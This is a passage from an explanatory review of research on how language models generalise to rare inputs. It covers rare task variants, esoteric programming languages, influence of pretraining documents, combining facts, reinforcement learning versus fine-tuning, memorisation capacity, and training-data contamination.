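In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests from *Embers of Autoregression* on o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. They found that o1-preview did far better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters.

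The effect of frequency returned when the tasks were harder. On ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It also tended to write more intermediate text for unlikely answers. It wrote far more for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, although its accuracy on the two was almost the same. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of frequency without removing it. Current models are much stronger, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how they perform.

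*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses programming languages that few people write in. It gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 problems to solve in each language. The prompts included the language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The table gives the best score of any model with any prompting method, some of which allowed five attempts with error messages.

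| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models could evidently work out the algorithms, since the best of them solved every problem in Python. But they couldn't reliably express those algorithms in an unfamiliar language, even when given its rules. Three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. In earlier work that Sharma and Chopra cite, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a rare language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when a model can reuse something it already does well.

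Rarity is only part of the reason for the low scores, because the inventors of these languages made them hard on purpose. Brainfuck has just eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The scores also don't follow the number of projects. Befunge-98 has less than a twentieth as many projects as Brainfuck, but its best score is almost twice as high. A better test of rarity alone would compare languages of equal difficulty. Stronger models have appeared since.

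### Which training documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of reuse in the training data. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions on arithmetic, slopes or linear equations. The team estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had influenced each answer.

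Feldman's definition of memorisation would require retraining the models without each document in turn, which takes far too much computation. *Influence functions* instead estimate how the probability of an answer would change if training gave a document slightly more weight. The team checked the method on a smaller fine-tuning task, where removing the documents with the highest scores and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

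For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents often included one that stated the answer. For the mathematical questions they almost never did:

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found steps of the solution in documents outside the top 500, so the missing answers were not simply absent from the sample.

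Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such link. Documents that gave code or a formula for finding a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Such a document helps with every slope question, just as the timing of one red toy helps the additive model predict every other red toy.

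Five million documents are a small part of the pretraining data, and documents outside the sample may have mattered more. Ruis and colleagues concede that the models might rely on very rare documents for mathematics, but consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so relevant. A more important limit is that they chose types of problem that the models already solved with at least 80% accuracy. The results explain how the models solve familiar kinds of problem with new numbers, but may not apply to problems the models often get wrong.

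### Combining facts from different sources

A model trained on texts by many authors may be able to answer questions that none of them could, because each author knows only some facts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with invented people and places, so that the model could not have learned the answers in earlier training. Simulated authors wrote the training texts, and each knew only one group of related facts.

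A model with one billion parameters was trained on six million paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, such as the birthplace of someone's employer, in which one author knew both halves. It was then tested on two-step facts whose halves came from different authors. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but combined them correctly in only 34% of cases. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have been correct in 20%.

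Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Rewording the single facts in different ways raised it from 34% to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate person or place raised it to over 60%, probably because each step then required only something that one author had written. As in the smaller transformers, storing both facts wasn't enough for the model to combine them without naming the intermediate.

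A model can outdo its sources more easily when they make different mistakes about the same facts. When 100 authors each got only a fifth of the facts right, a smaller model got over 80% right, because their correct answers were the same and their wrong answers varied.

### Learning steps that a model can recombine

Developers usually refine a language model in two stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two stages on tasks that combine 24 operations on strings of letters and vary in which earlier results each operation uses.

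All the models began with fine-tuning on worked three-step solutions. Some then had 300 steps of reinforcement learning, either on single operations or on three-step tasks. The test used unseen four-step combinations:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on three-step tasks | 42.6% |

Practising the parts separately therefore helped much less than practising them together. In another test, the team left eight operations out of the reinforcement learning. Adding them back one at a time did not restore accuracy on longer tasks, but adding back combinations that contained them largely did. Results were best when the two stages used entirely different combinations.

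According to the team, worked solutions show the operations in fixed combinations, and reinforcement learning separates them by trying variations. Models in the three-step condition were also trained to write longer solutions, which may account for part of their advantage. Some of the unseen combinations may also have had equivalents in training. Even the best model failed on more than half of the four-step tasks, so it had not learned a fully general way to combine the operations.

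Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo 3, a model with seven billion parameters, at three points in its post-training. Each version added numbers of two, four or six digits. Dalton then gave each version the steps the others had written and asked for the final answer. All three versions were more accurate with steps from the last version, which had been through reinforcement learning. The last stage seems to have improved how the model wrote its steps more than how it used them. But the last version often failed to finish its answers to six-digit sums, although the procedure for adding is the same at any length.

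### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small GPT-style transformers by training them on random data, which no rule could predict. Each training sequence had 64 tokens (the pieces into which models split text), each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits of information and a sequence carried 704. They calculated how many bits each trained model saved in describing its training sequences. This total rose with the amount of training data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

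A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Doubling the number of bits used for each parameter raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The figure varies between studies. Earlier work estimated about 2 bits, and the networks of Song and Ye stored only about 0.8.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model with eight billion parameters, that model can store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 520 tokens. It can't store most of its training text word for word. But if a fact took 100 bits, the model would have room for almost 300 million facts, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain why it misses a particular rare fact.

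Ordinary text contains patterns as well as arbitrary details, so a model can predict some of it without having stored it. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on much more data. If p is the probability that each model gives a text, then

memorised bits = log2(p of trained model / p of reference model)

or zero if the reference model gives the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model 2⁻⁶⁰. The trained model has then memorised 40 bits of it. For the answer to a sum, both models may give a probability near 1, and the number of memorised bits is close to zero. The result depends on the reference model, because any pattern that it has missed counts as memorisation.

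As the training text grew, the models memorised more of it until they reached their capacity, then memorised less as they began to generalise. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, they completed passages from it word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, so an exact completion does not prove that a model memorised the passage.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that the Pythia models could reproduce from their public training data. Most had appeared in the data at least six times. Others followed a simple pattern, such as a numbered list, which a model can continue without having seen it. The rest were rare and had no such pattern. They made up 4.5% of the reproduced passages in the smallest model and 11.3% in the largest, which had 12 billion parameters, so larger models memorised more rare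 text.

Comparing a model before and after training can also separate the two. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) excluded passages that a model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. After one pass through a million passages, a Pythia model had memorised 0.015% of web text and 4.6% of a collection of company emails. In another family of models, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the memorisation rate by 1.3 to 1.8, depending on the type of text.

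### New proofs and unknown training data

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open problems. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have retrieved them. This is strong evidence against the view that language models only retrieve stored cases. A new proof may consist largely of familiar definitions and techniques, but choosing and arranging them correctly is a demanding case of generalising to a new combination.

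The proofs are a poor guide to which rare inputs a model will fail on. A model can attempt a proof many times, and a mathematician or a program can check the results, so only one attempt needs to succeed. Someone who asks about an obscure event usually gets one answer and may be unable to check it. Mathematics also consists of rules that hold in every case, whereas a model can't work out the year a library opened by reasoning. Problems that are hard for people may also use methods that are common in the training data.

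Outside mathematics, it is often hard to establish that a case was absent from a model's training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on rare knowledge, points out that developers generally don't disclose this data. Its measure of rarity comes from a public collection of text, so it can't show how often a fact appeared in any particular model's training data. Searching the training data for exact copies of test questions isn't enough, because reworded copies can also raise a model's score.

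One could instead try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a text. The standard test is whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Morris and colleagues' formula implies that this test does no better than chance on an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The model with eight billion parameters trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

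Open training data make it easier to check whether a model has already seen a test case, though the check is rarely complete. Dalton compared the test sums with Olmo 3's public post-training data, but not its pretraining data, and found few exact matches for sums of four or six digits. Even without checking the pretraining data, a random pair of six-digit numbers is very unlikely to appear in any training set, because there are about 810 billion such pairs. This argument doesn't work for facts, because a test fact has to come from some written source, which may be in the training data.

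Controlled tests avoid the problem by using invented facts or tasks whose training examples the researchers choose. They can show whether a model learned to reverse a fact or combine two steps, and whether a change in the data made it succeed. They can't show how often a commercial model will fail on its users' rare questions, since that depends on what the model has seen. A developer with all the training data could measure both by counting how often each test fact appears and then retraining smaller models with more or fewer copies of it.
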